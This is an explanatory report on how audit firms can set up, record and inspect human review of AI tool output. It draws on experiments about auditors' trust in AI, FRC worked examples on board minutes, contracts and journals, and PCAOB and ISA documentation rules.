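A clerk who misunderstands a clause affects the contracts on one desk, but a model may make the same mistake in 1,200 contracts, for example by treating "subject to acceptance" as a formality. The first reviewer to notice will see only one small discrepancy. If the reviewer explains it away, the same error in the other 1,199 contracts will also be accepted.

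## Setting up human review so that it catches AI errors

A reviewer who thinks the tool has misread a contract has to decide whether to trust the tool or their own reading. In experiments, auditors have dismissed real problems that a machine had found, and they have also been less careful because a machine did the work. A firm has to design its reviews to guard against both mistakes.

### When auditors trust a machine too little

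In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested how auditors respond when their own firm's evidence contradicts the client's. The details here come from an earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*. The participants were 170 audit seniors from the four largest firms, with about four years' experience on average. Each led the audit of a fictional bank's loan-loss estimate, which depended on the value of the property securing the loans. The bank had valued the property higher than the audit firm did, which added $28 million to the bank's earnings.

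Some auditors read that the firm's specialists had produced the contrary figures, and others that its AI system had. The figures were the same, and so was the description of their accuracy. The researchers also varied how the bank had updated its property values. These are the average corrections that the auditors proposed:

| How the bank updated its values | Specialists disagreed | AI system disagreed |
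|---|---|---|
| Systematically, from market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| By its loan officers' judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

Only the gap in the first row is statistically significant. In that row, the auditors wanted the bank to correct 71% of the difference when people had found it, but only 40% when the AI had. Psychologists call this tendency to discount a computer's advice "algorithm aversion." In this experiment it appeared only when the bank's method looked rigorous, although the bank's values were equally high in both versions.

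The result is fairly fragile. The researchers excluded 29 people who misremembered key facts of the case, and when their answers are included, the combined effect of source and method is no longer significant. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so auditors who use it every week may react differently.

One reason for the aversion may be that auditors feel their skills are under threat. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments in which auditors wrote about either their strongest or their weakest professional skills, then worked on a case in which some of the advice relied heavily on AI. Writing for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the researchers explain that experienced auditors who lacked the digital skills their firms now want reacted defensively to such advice. Discounting good advice also led auditors to accept aggressive estimates from management.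 Gies College of Business (2025) also reports a study by Benjamin Commerford and Jenny Ulla in which people's reliance on an AI tool changed with how the firm described the tool's ability to adapt.

Auditors who drop an AI finding to avoid an argument with the client may be overestimating how much the client would object. In an experiment at the Wisconsin School of Business, financial managers had to settle on a value for a patent after an auditor challenged their estimate. Managers whose companies used AI came nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person.

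### When they trust it too much

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, explains that automation bias takes two forms. People make errors of commission when they follow a tool's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the tool didn't flag.

Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, gave auditors the same work but varied whether a colleague or an automated tool had done it. The auditors were less skeptical when the tool had done it. Peters found no sign that this lapse carried over to their next task.

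Auditors are also less curious about tests they didn't build. North Carolina State University's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment with 173 auditors by Xiaoxing Li, Anna Gold, Joseph Brazel and Justin Leiby. A data test showed that a company's sales mostly fitted its other figures and the industry's trends, with one exception that suggested possible fraud. The researchers asked whether the auditors would do more work and raise the matter with their boss or the company's management.

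| Where the test came from | Auditors who followed up |
|---|---|
| The auditor had developed it | 54% |
| The auditor had inherited it | 26% |
| The auditor had inherited it with a memo on how it was developed | 34% |

The drop from 54% to 26% is large. The benefit of the memo is much less certain, because if the three groups were about the same size, it changed the answers of only about five people. But a memo takes very little effort to write, so firms should probably write one anyway. The main finding matters a great deal for central certification, because under that system somebody else built almost every tool an audit team uses.

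Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports an experiment in which auditors' belief that a data tool was sophisticated could also bias their judgement. The bias disappeared when a supervisor voiced concern that auditors had been overlooking evidence of misstatements. A manager can raise this concern in one sentence at the start of a review.

The largest test of whether experts correct an AI's errors comes from teaching. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score and told them that either a person or an AI had given it. According to Monash University's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they thought it came from an AI. Teachers aren't auditors, but their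 task is close to an audit reviewer's because both check a proposed answer against the original document.

The teachers did not overrule a harsh machine, but the auditors in the bank experiment did, perhaps because they faced a client with a well-presented case. In most of these experiments, people took the course that caused less work or less conflict. They trusted the tool too much when its answer let them finish, and too little when it contradicted a figure that the client defended well. This pattern comes partly from the design of audit experiments, in which researchers usually include a problem and measure whether auditors pursue it.

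Telling staff to trust AI less could therefore backfire, because they might dismiss more of its warnings. It would be better to ask reviewers for evidence from outside the tool before they clear a serious warning or rely on an all-clear.

### What happens in real offices

Experiments last about an hour, and people may behave differently after using a tool for months. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied accountants already using generative AI for bookkeeping. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that AI users finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers that were 12% more detailed.

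The software showed a confidence level for each suggestion. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants stepped in when that level fell, while junior staff were more likely to accept even suggestions marked as uncertain. Some juniors, however, used the suggestions too little, as CFO Dive reports. Showing confidence levels therefore mainly helps reviewers who already know how to respond to them.

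These firms had chosen to adopt AI, and better-run firms may adopt it sooner. Choi and Xie planned a controlled experiment with about 300 accountants to address this self-selection. The economics blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) points out that nearly all the people surveyed used the software of the company that worked with the researchers. More detail in a ledger also doesn't make it more accurate.

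The best-known field study of audit firms, *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues, 2022), used employees' résumés to measure how many AI specialists each firm employed. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment was associated with a 5.0% fall in the likelihood of a restatement (a correction to published accounts) and a 0.9% fall in fees. The number of accounting employees was 3.6% lower after three years and 7.1% lower after four.

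Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, have since challenged the finding on jobs. They identified AI staff in the same way but compared 648 US audit offices from 2011 to 2019. Offices that hired AI staff later had 4.3% more auditor jobs, mostly at junior and mid-level. Law and Shen also argue that the earlier result may depend on how the analysis accounts for firm size and Big Four membership.

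Both studies linked AI to better audits. Law and Shen found fewer serious restatements and more accurate opinions on whether companies could stay in business. But both studies cover a period before auditors used language models, and both counted AI specialists instead of observing reviews, so they don't show whether a firm's reviewers are catching the tool's mistakes.

### Before the reviewer opens the output

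A reviewer can first write down what they expect to see, just as an auditor should estimate the number of flags before running a matching test. Before a tool lists the refund clauses in 4,000 contracts, the reviewer might write that about 300 should have one and that the largest customer's contract certainly does. Without the note, a list of 40 clauses would probably look reasonable.

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence from outside auditing that people rely less blindly on an AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a similar protocol for accountants but doesn't assume that the benefit carries over to professional accounting. It warns that compulsory checks use up scarce time, can become a formality, and may make people cling to a first view that was wrong.

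Those warnings are a reason to keep the step small. Writing an expectation for each of 1,000 flagged items would take 33 hours at two minutes each, and most of the notes would soon be copies of one another. Writing one expectation for the whole population takes a few minutes. If it differs from the output, the reviewer should open some contracts before deciding which to believe. The reviewer could also argue against the tool's conclusion. Peters tested a prompt of this kind on auditors, and it reduced the loss of skepticism.

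A reviewer who reads the source before the AI's summary can notice what the summary left out. Starting with the summary shows the reviewer which points the model selected, and the reviewer may then read the source only to confirm them. The FRC suggests that a reviewer may form an independent view by reading the source, but it cites no experiment on which to read first, and none of the audit experiments above tested this. The case for reading the source first rests on the evidence about deciding first, which is a closely related but different question.

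Reviewers have time to read short sources in full. Twelve sets of board minutes at 15 pages each would take about six hours at two minutes a page. Nobody can read 4,000 contracts this way, but a reviewer can read the sample they are checking, with the model's answers hidden until they have recorded their own.

### Links, second models and planted errors

Explanations from an AI can make people rely on it even more. But *Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This is a good reason to require links to the source. If a tool reports a 90-day refund period and links directly to the clause, a reviewer can check it in 20 seconds. A paragraph of fluent reasoning without a link may take longer to check than the contract takes to read.

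The reviewer still has to open the links to the sources that AI cites. *AI Output* (Hom, 2026) describes well-known accounting firms that published material in which some of the AI's cited sources didn't exist, and their human reviewers hadn't noticed. Software can check that a cited passage exists and that any quoted words appear in it, which leaves the reviewer to judge whether the passage supports the statement.

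Links alone don't reveal omissions, but software can use them to list the source passages that no statement in the summary cites. Most of these will be trivial, but a reviewer who skims them may find something important that the summary left out, such as a lawsuit.

A second model can critique the first model's work. The FRC reasons that different models have different capabilities and biases, and that even the same model can usefully review its own work if the prompt gives it different priorities. The guidance gives no figures on how many errors this catches, which depends heavily on how often the two models make the same mistake.

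Suppose the first model misreads 200 of the 4,000 contracts, and the second catches 80% of the errors it doesn't share. If it shares none, 40 errors remain. If both models misread the same unusual clause in 100 of the contracts, the second catches 80 of the other 100 errors, and 120 remain. If it also wrongly flags 3% of the 3,800 correct readings, people have 114 false alarms to clear.

A second model that checks the first model's answer may also defer to it, as people do. *Trusting the Tool* examines this problem in language models that check software for security flaws using another program's findings. A sensible precaution is to have the second model read the contract and answer the question before it sees the first model's answer. Reviewers should also know that agreement between two models is weak evidence when both might have learned the same misreading.

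Planting errors is the only measure on this list that also shows whether the others work. A firm can use the share of planted errors that reviewers catch to adjust its samples. Planted errors also give reviewers feedback that an ordinary audit doesn't, since an auditor who misses a real error may never find out. gentic.news' *Wharton Study*, a news summary of an experiment on AI advice, reports that incentives and feedback led people to accept fewer wrong answers but didn't eliminate the problem.

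Nobody seems to have published a trial of planted errors in live audit reviews. A firm could run one quite easily by copying the design of the teachers' experiment. It would give different reviewers the same work with the same planted error, tell some that a trainee had prepared it and others that an AI had, and compare how many in each group caught the error. The firm would have to tell everyone the truth afterwards.

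### How much work each reviewer gets, and which items go higher

No study described here gives a safe number of items per reviewer. The old surveys of time budgets are a good reason to expect worse work under pressure, but they don't show whether quality drops after 50 items or 500. The safe number probably varies with the task, since comparing two dates is much less tiring than judging a contract.

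A firm can find out how long its reviewers can work before they start missing more errors by planting errors throughout the day. Suppose that, across many teams, reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors in their first two hours and 40 of 100 after six hours. The firm should then move some of the late work to another day or another person. This makes the review take longer, and time is short near a reporting deadline, so the firm needs to plan for it in advance.

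In the bookkeeping study, juniors often accepted suggestions that the software had marked as uncertain, so a firm shouldn't rely on juniors to escalate such items to someone more senior. The system can send them straight to an experienced reviewer instead.

But uncertainty is a poor test on its own, because a model can be wrong even when its reported uncertainty is low. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* stresses that the likelihood a model gives to its next word isn't the probability that an accounting conclusion is correct. The firm also needs rules that don't depend on the tool. If the 50 largest contracts bring in 40% of revenue, a senior auditor could read all of them, regardless of the tool's output, in about 38 hours at 45 minutes each. The same person could read contracts with related companies and those signed in the last week of the year. These rules rest mostly on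 common sense and long practice in auditing, but misreading a contract with the largest customer matters more than misreading one with a small customer.

### The FRC's first example: board minutes

The FRC's two worked examples show how an imaginary firm combines such measures. In the first, a language model summarises a company's board minutes to help the auditor identify risks. The firm worries that the model will omit, distort or invent something.

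The tool divides the minutes into numbered segments so that readers can trace each statement in the summary to its source. It summarises each meeting separately, then searches all the minutes together for themes that would not be apparent from any single meeting, and combines the results. Specialists have written and tested the prompts, which instruct the model to include a matter when its relevance is unclear.

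The auditor then reads the minutes. The firm also requires a closer look at the cited segments when part of the summary conflicts with what the auditor knew about the company or affects the risk assessment. It suggests giving this job to a team member who understands the company.

Having a person read the minutes is a safeguard only if that person knows what matters. Suppose the October minutes mention in half a sentence that the company will leave its Leeds factory in the spring, and the AI summary leaves this out. The lease may require the company to restore the building, which could mean a large provision in the accounts. Someone who has visited the factory will probably notice the half-sentence, while a new joiner might read past it.

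This tool saves less time than you might expect from a summary, because a person still reads everything. The imaginary firm considered a more complex tool that might have allowed a lighter review, but it doubted that current models would be consistent enough and judged the simpler tool with a full reading more efficient. That seems right for minutes, because they are short and one missed sentence can change the whole audit plan.

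Auditors might also mistake a good summary for a complete account of the company's year. Boards don't discuss everything, and a finance director who is hiding something won't raise it at a meeting. The firm's training therefore explains how the summary fits into the wider risk assessment, and the firm leaves its other risk procedures unchanged.

### The FRC's second example: contracts

In the second example, a tool selects the contracts that auditors will test for misstated revenue. The tool's model first extracts certain information from every contract. Some of it is a plain warning sign, such as a refund, a bonus or an unusually long term. Other information requires judgement, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually or all at once. A calculator then combines the results into a score, and auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold.

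The FRC lists four ways the output can go wrong. The examples in the table are invented.

| What goes wrong | Example | Who is best placed to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for the wrong content | It doesn't mention customers' rights to return goods | The accounting specialists who help write the prompt |
| The model extracts the wrong content | It skips a refund clause in an appendix | The central team that tests extraction |
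| The model misjudges the content | It treats an uncertain bonus as guaranteed | The central team that tests evaluation, or the auditor if the model asks for help |
| The weights or the threshold are wrong | One very serious warning sign isn't enough to select a contract | The specialists who set and test the scores |

Most of this checking takes place before the audit begins. During the audit, the team considers whether the overall result fits what it knows about the company, answers the questions the model escalates, and tests the selected contracts. The team can see which warning signs led to each selection and aim its tests at them.

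The FRC regards the tool's performance in central tests as a good proxy for its performance on audits, because people don't correct its classifications in either case. The proxy is good only if the client's contracts resemble the test contracts. The most useful change to the example would be to add a random sample of the contracts that the tool left out. A team that read 59 contracts chosen this way would find out whether the tool was failing badly on this client.

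### Why the FRC sets no fixed amount of review

Both examples describe testing, but neither specifies a required accuracy rate or number of items to review. The FRC leaves these to professional judgement, partly because the quality of a summary is hard to quantify. A summary that omits a lawsuit is unusable even if it is otherwise flawless, while one with 20 clumsy sentences may still be usable.

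The amount of review also depends on the firm's other audit procedures. The imaginary firm accepts more errors from the minutes tool because its auditors also read the minutes themselves. For the contract tool, it subtracts the assurance that other procedures provide from the assurance it needs about revenue, then works out how good the tool's selection has to be.

The FRC gives no figures for this, but a simple calculation shows how much the answer can vary. Suppose a firm wants an 80% chance of catching a misstated contract, and auditors who test one recognise the misstatement 90% of the time.

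| Chance that other procedures catch it | Chance needed from the contract procedure | Share of misstated contracts the tool must select |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 20% | 75% | 83% |

In the first row, the two procedures both miss the contract 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4) if they fail independently. A tool that selects 75% of misstated contracts would be good enough for that audit but not for the one in the second row. A single accuracy threshold for all audits would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

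The firm can also adjust the score threshold. A lower threshold selects more contracts and misses fewer bad ones, but auditors have to test the extra contracts.

One could reasonably object that this much freedom lets a firm decide that whatever it already does is enough. Audit firms naturally prefer flexibility, and according to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, the regulator developed the guidance through a working group that includes eight of them.

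The FRC could deal with much of the problem without setting a threshold itself. It could ask each firm to write down, before testing a tool, how many errors of each kind it would tolerate and how much human review it was assuming. A firm could still choose badly, but it couldn't quietly lower its standard after seeing the results.

### Who will be able to spot the errors?

The FRC expects reviewers to be competent to identify errors in the output, which for some tools requires specialists. Auditors have traditionally acquired much of this competence by doing the work that AI now does. The seniors in the bank experiment had about four years' experience. Someone who joins a firm in late 2026 will have the same experience around the end of 2030, but may never have matched a year-end sale to its delivery note by hand.

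*How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?* is a research proposal without results. In it, Holmstrom and Peters predict that AI will weaken auditors' motivation and, through it, their judgement. They expect juniors to learn less from experience, have less control over their work and deal more with systems than with colleagues. In the planned experiments, some auditors would do a task on loan losses themselves while others would prompt an AI to do it. Both experiments would measure motivation, and the second would also measure judgement on a later task.

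In its early findings, the University of Manchester's *Helping accountants use generative AI responsibly and effectively* also describes client meetings, fieldwork and mentoring as vital to professional judgement.

The firms have responded by retraining staff to work with the new tools, and they present AI as a way to strengthen auditors instead of replacing them. Juniors would spend less time on routine matching and start reviewing and analysing earlier. Law and Shen's study of 34,839 job advertisements fits this plan, since offices with AI staff asked for more cognitive and customer-service skills. But the advertisements don't show whether recruits learn to catch a model's mistakes.

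Some evidence suggests that AI can make up for missing experience. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes an experiment in which novices with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it. Experienced auditors with AI did best. AI may therefore improve first drafts, but identifying risks with a tool's help is a different skill from noticing that the tool is wrong. The bookkeeping study came closer to testing the second skill, and juniors did worse in it.

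Even that comparison doesn't prove that manual work made the seniors better reviewers. People who are good at spotting errors may be more likely to stay in the profession and be promoted. If so, some of today's juniors will become good reviewers however they spend their first years, but firms that rely on this would take a considerable risk.

Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust* reports a poll by the software company Caseware in which 88% of auditors saw at least some risk that AI would undermine professional judgement. They generally trusted first-year staff to use AI only for routine administration, gathering and summarising information, and reviewing data for patterns. Summarising is an odd task to consider safe for a beginner, because it takes a good deal of knowledge to notice what a summary has left out.

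There may also be fewer juniors to train. ifa's *How AI may create a new accounting generation gap* interprets American payroll data as a sign that employers in many industries are hiring fewer young people as routine work disappears. Law and Shen found the opposite for audit offices up to 2019, and none of the 11 partners they interviewed thought AI had replaced auditors or would do so. Neither source establishes whether audit firms are hiring fewer juniors now.

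Firms could keep some manual work for training. A junior might test 60 sales by hand, which took 30 hours in the earlier example, before seeing the tool's results. The team would get an independent check on the tool, and the junior would learn what the documents look like.

That alone wouldn't teach juniors to recognise errors, because real errors are too rare. If one sale in 1,000 is wrong, a junior who tests 60 sales on each of five audits a year will meet an error about once every three years. Firms would also need practice files from old audits, with real and planted errors, so that a junior could work through 20 files in an afternoon and find out the same day which errors they had missed.

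## Recording, supervising and inspecting the review

An auditor's sign-off can look the same whether they caught the AI misreading a refund clause or never opened the contract. The audit file therefore has to show managers, quality reviewers and inspectors what the auditor did to check the AI's work.

### What the file has to show

The PCAOB's documentation standard, *AS 1215*, requires auditors to record their procedures, evidence and conclusions. The file must clearly show that somebody did the work and name that person, the reviewer and the date of the review. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to use the file to understand what the team did, when, how much and with what results. ISA 230, the international standard, has a similar test and also requires the file to record the extent of the review.

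If someone finds a gap in the file after it has closed, the firm needs other persuasive evidence that the work took place. An oral explanation alone isn't enough.

Three more of the PCAOB's rules matter for AI work:

- The auditor must keep information about significant issues that contradicts the final conclusion. A serious warning from a tool therefore stays in the file even if the auditor decides it was wrong.
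- The file should identify the items that the auditor inspected. For a random sample, that means details such as the contract numbers. For every payment above $10,000, a description of the selection is enough.
- For significant contracts, the file should contain copies or abstracts.

Keeping a copy of the contract costs almost nothing and is safer than keeping only an AI summary, which a firm might argue is an abstract. If the model misread the contract, a file with only the summary would preserve the mistake but not the wording that reveals it.

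The partner and other supervisors must finish their reviews before the firm releases its report. The firm then has 14 days to complete the file. The PCAOB (2024) shortened this from 45 days when it revised its supervision and documentation standards. The board explained in the Federal Register (2024) that a shorter period leaves less opportunity to alter files improperly and lets inspections start sooner. After the deadline, auditors may add to the file if they record the date, the reason and their name, but they may not delete anything. They must keep the file for seven years.

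### When a signature is enough

| Duty | Would a name, a date and a tick be enough? |
|---|---|
| Record who reviewed the work and when (AS 1215) | Yes |
| Record the date and extent of the review (ISA 230) | No, because the extent is missing |
| Let an experienced auditor understand the procedure and its results (AS 1215 and ISA 230) | No |
| Supervisor: evaluate whether the work met its objective and supports the conclusion (AS 1201) | No, but the signature may be the only trace of the evaluation |
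| Partner: review the significant judgements and determine that the evidence is sufficient (AS 1201 and ISA 220) | No, with the same weakness |
| Quality reviewer: evaluate the significant judgements, and record which documents they read and when they approved the report (AS 1220) | No, though a list of documents doesn't show how carefully anyone read them |

The PCAOB's rules don't require the file to show everything a supervisor has to do. A manager who spent two hours comparing contracts with the tool's output may leave the same record as one who only clicked "approve".

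This mattered less when a junior did the underlying work by hand, because the junior's working paper listed the 60 sales and what each document showed. When a tool does the comparison, the junior's check of its output may be the only human work on those sales. A name and a date might seem enough if the team treats that check as a review, but if the team treats it as an audit procedure, the file has to explain what the junior opened and found. Treating it as an audit procedure is much better, because otherwise the file could contain no account of any human work.

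The quality reviewer depends on the same records. If the team's decision to rely on a tool was a significant judgement, the reviewer should see what people found when they checked its output for this client, as well as the firm's certificate.

### What to keep

The IAASB published non-binding guidance on documenting automated tools in April 2020, but its 2025 catalogue lists several questions that persist. These include whether auditors must keep the input data and the full output, and whether they must keep every change to the criteria or only the last.

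Keeping all the input data makes it easiest to repeat the work, but it means holding thousands of a client's confidential contracts for seven years. A firm could instead keep copies of the significant contracts and those a person read, plus a digital fingerprint of each of the others. A fingerprint is a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could use it to confirm that a contract the client produces later is the one the tool read, but couldn't recover a contract the client had deleted.

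Deciding whether to record prompts is easier, because a prompt takes up only a few lines and its wording can explain an error. For example, an AI asked to find "refund clauses" may miss a right to return goods for credit.

Auditors need to record changes to the criteria because the last run can hide items that earlier runs flagged, as it did in the example of two million sales. AS 1215 partly covers this by requiring auditors to document, as significant findings, results that call for a significant change to planned procedures. But an auditor could argue that ignoring differences under $50 was not a significant change. A log with one line per run would avoid this dispute if it gave the new rule, the reason for it and the number of flagged items before and after. The log could leave out runs that failed because of a typing error.

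Whether auditors need to keep the full output depends on the tool. A fixed matching rule gives the same result every time, so the rule and the data may be enough to recreate it. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and its supplier may withdraw that version long before the seven-year retention period ends, so auditors need to save its full output. For 4,000 contracts, that could be a spreadsheet with 4,000 rows.

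The IAASB also asks whether the "experienced auditor" is someone who has used the tool. If so, the file could be short. The PCAOB's definition covers knowledge of auditing, the client's industry and its accounting issues, but not software. It would be sensible to write the file for an auditor who has never seen the tool, since an inspector may well not have seen it.

### Why the IAASB's draft leaves the questions open

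The IAASB gave documentation high priority and included it in the scope of the project that produced the August 2026 drafts. However, the proposed ISA 500 contains no specific documentation requirements, and the IAASB asks in its consultation whether respondents agree with that.

One reason is that ISA 230 already requires auditors to document their evidence. The AUASB made this point in an earlier paper, which noted that the IAASB wasn't exploring documentation separately. Another reason is that the board generally prefers principles to technology-specific rules, since a rule about saving prompts could soon be outdated.

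The package does tighten documentation elsewhere. According to the AUASB, a change to ISA 315 would clarify what auditors record when they reconsider material balances they had not judged significant. The March version of the guidance on tools also advised a more extensive evaluation when auditors can't easily trace a tool's output to its inputs or replicate it. That gives auditors a practical reason to keep the inputs but doesn't require them to.

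The IAASB's approach is defensible, because a file that nobody outside the team could follow would already fail ISA 230's test. But auditors have kept asking these questions while that test has been in force. A few worked examples would probably help more than a new requirement.

### The FRC's example of a tool that selects journals

The most detailed regulatory advice so far is the UK FRC's *AI in audit* (June 2025), which combines a worked example with guidance on documentation. Neither part is binding, and inspectors still judge firms only against the standards.

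In the example, an imaginary firm audits a listed retailer and wants to find fraudulent journal entries. Its tool combines a machine-learning model, which finds entries that are unusual for this company, with fixed rules that look for known warning signs. The firm keeps the rules because the model may miss a bad entry that recurs all year. The tool weighs the results together, and the team must follow up every journal above a threshold.

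The tool also identifies which features made a journal look unusual, and the team has to understand why the model's selection was reasonable. In the example, the model selects some journals because their values are uncommon for entries with that description at that time. The team finds that the values are correct, which suggests that the other journals with the same description may be the unusual ones. It examines those too and finds that their descriptions are wrong but the transactions are genuine. The team then records why it concluded that none of the journals was fraudulent and why it believes the description errors are not more widespread.

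Suppose the tool flags 12 "store refund" journals of about £40 because 300 others with that description are for about £4,000. A team that wrote only "12 investigated, all valid" would have cleared the normal refunds without examining the 300 strange ones, even though the reason for the flag pointed to them.

The guidance divides the record between the firm's central files and the audit file:

| Central files | Audit file |
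|---|---|
| What the tool does and when it is suitable | What the team used it for on this audit, and why it was suitable |
| How the firm developed and tested it | Evidence that the firm approved it |
| Which versions the firm approved, and when | The version the team used, unless the software blocks all but the latest approved one |
| Training, including how to reduce automation bias | Any changes to the settings, and the data or prompts the team put in |
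| How users can understand its results | How the team made sure the data were complete and accurate |

The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of the record it can keep centrally. The audit file needs more detail when a team uses an unusual tool, or uses a common one in an unusual way. This approach is fairly clear about prompts, but it might let a team describe the data it used without keeping a copy.

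The FRC also warns that too much documentation takes time away from the audit. If a team uses a language model to research a company and checks every statement against the cited source, it may need to document less about the model. That is reasonable, though these checks don't address information the model left out.

### Two notes on the same contract review

Suppose a team uses a tool to find rights of return in 4,000 sales contracts. This invented note records only approval:

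> Ran the firm's approved contract tool on the client's sales contracts. Reviewed the output. No issues found.
>
> Prepared by J. Shah, 18 August 2026. Reviewed and approved by M. Cole, 20 August 2026.

This one lets an inspector repeat the check:

> This test looks for contracts that let customers return goods, because returns may reduce revenue for the year to 30 June 2026. The client exported 4,000 contracts on 3 August, including at least one for every customer in the sales ledger (comparison at C-5). Version 3.2 of the tool reviewed them using library prompt 14, unchanged (approval at C-1, full output at C-6). Before opening the output, J. Shah wrote down an expected total of about 300 contracts with a right of return. J. Shah also read all 40 later amendments and a random 59 of the other 3,960 contracts (numbers and readings at C-7). The tool listed 286 contracts. It had read the 59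 correctly but missed a 60-day right of return in amendment 17, and a search for the same wording found six more contracts that it had missed. Sales under the seven total $310,000, and all seven were added to the detailed tests at C-8. J. Shah prepared this record on 18 August 2026. On 20 August, M. Cole reopened amendment 17 and ten of the 59 contracts and agreed with the readings.

| Only in the second note | What an inspector can do with it |
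|---|---|
| The purpose | Judge whether a list of contracts was the right evidence |
| The export date and the comparison with the ledger | Look for missing contracts |
| The version, the prompt and the saved output | Confirm the approval, and run the tool again if that version still exists |
| The expected total | See whether the result should have surprised the team |
| The contract numbers and readings | Open the same contracts and compare |
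| The missed amendment and the search | Judge whether the team looked for the same error elsewhere |
| The contracts the manager reopened | Distinguish the manager's review from a click |

Writing the second note might take half an hour longer. The reading needed to write it takes more effort, and the first team may or may not have done that reading.

The second note is also easier to criticise. An inspector could object that 59 clean contracts still leave room for almost 200 misread ones among the 3,960, and ask why the team didn't read more. Writing less to avoid such criticism would be a mistake under AS 1215, because a firm that can't demonstrate its work is in a worse position than one whose sample was arguably too small.

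Firms could turn the second note into a template. In a late 2024 speech, *PCAOB Chair Williams Urges Firms to “Keep Up Momentum”*, Erica Williams reported that standard processes, tools and templates were associated with better audits at the six largest US networks. This is only a correlation, and staff can fill in a template without doing the work.

A language model could also write the second note in seconds, including the numbers of contracts that nobody opened, so a detailed file is now much weaker evidence of effort than it used to be. Automatic logs of which documents a reviewer opened, and for how long, would help an inspector test the note. A reviewer can leave a contract open without reading it, but 59 contracts opened in two minutes would be hard to explain, much like BF Borgers' sign-offs within seconds.

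### The three faults inspectors keep finding

The three recurring faults in the IAASB's catalogue could all occur in a contract review. The examples here are invented.

- **Unreliable inputs:** the team runs a contract tool on whatever the client's sales department sends and never checks for missing contracts.
- **No check that the procedure worked as designed:** the tool reads only the first 20 pages of each contract, and the refund clause is on page 31.
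- **Outputs that don't serve the purpose:** the team treats a list of contracts with refund clauses as evidence that the company recorded the right revenue.

An inspector couldn't use the first of the two notes to rule out any of these. The catalogue gives no counts and covers technology in general, so it doesn't show how common the faults are or how many involved AI.

An earlier, unfinished draft of ISA 500 contained a requirement aimed at all three. The IAASB paused that draft and later decided against any technology-related requirements. The general duty to evaluate relevance and reliability would still cover unreliable inputs, and auditors must still consider whether a procedure met its purpose. The argument for a specific requirement is that auditors were already making these mistakes under the general ones.

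### What a deficiency rate measures

The PCAOB's best-known inspection figure is the share of inspected audits with at least one deficiency in Part I.A of its reports. Williams said such a deficiency means the firm "failed to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence to support its opinion". In one example, the firm had done nothing to test revenue.

A company's accounts may be right even if its auditor tested none of the revenue. A good audit can also miss errors in the accounts, because it gives reasonable assurance, not certainty.

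The figure also does not represent all of a firm's audits, because inspectors choose many of the audits they inspect for their risk. Suppose a firm has 100 risky audits, of which 30% are deficient, and 400 ordinary ones, of which 10% are deficient. Overall, 14% of its audits are deficient. If inspectors pick 40 risky audits and ten ordinary ones, they should expect 13 of the 50 to be deficient, or 26%. If they pick only risky audits the following year, the expected rate rises to 30% although nothing at the firm has changed. Logothetis's plan to look for risky clients could raise the rate in this way.

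Williams reported significant improvement at the largest firms in the 2024 inspections, but noted in the same speech that corrections of US company accounts had reached a nine-year high. Cohn's August 2026 article also reported improved results at the six largest firms. Inspection results can improve while corrections are high because corrections often concern older audits and the two measure different things.

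The FRC grades each audit it inspects by how much improvement the audit needs, so its results aren't directly comparable with the PCAOB's rate. Both measures reflect judgements about audits, so a poor result on either doesn't show that the accounts were wrong.

Neither regulator's results can yet show much about the review of AI agents. The PCAOB's 2024 inspections mostly covered work from 2023 and early 2024, and the reports came out in 2025. On the same timetable, reports on audits of 2026 accounts would come out in 2028. Better results in 2026 therefore mostly reflect audits from before the firms launched their agents.

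### Has anyone been caught out over AI review?

It isn't clear that any public inspection finding or enforcement case up to early December 2026 was based on poor review of AI output. The FRC's March 2026 guidance on generative AI doesn't cite one. ACCA describes the guidance as codifying good practice rather than responding to quality deficiencies.

A case in which auditors failed to check an AI tool's work might be hard to recognise. An inspector who finds that nobody checked a tool's reading of the contracts can report that the auditor gathered too little evidence or supervised the work poorly, without mentioning AI, because those are the duties the auditor broke. The absence of a well-known case is therefore weak evidence that the reviews are good.

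The law firm DAC Beachcroft expects FRC investigators to ask why an audit firm chose the tool, how it tested the tool beforehand, how far the audit team used it and how people reviewed the output. The audit firm can answer the first two questions from its central files. If the team didn't make a record at the time of how it reviewed the output, nobody is likely to remember two years later.
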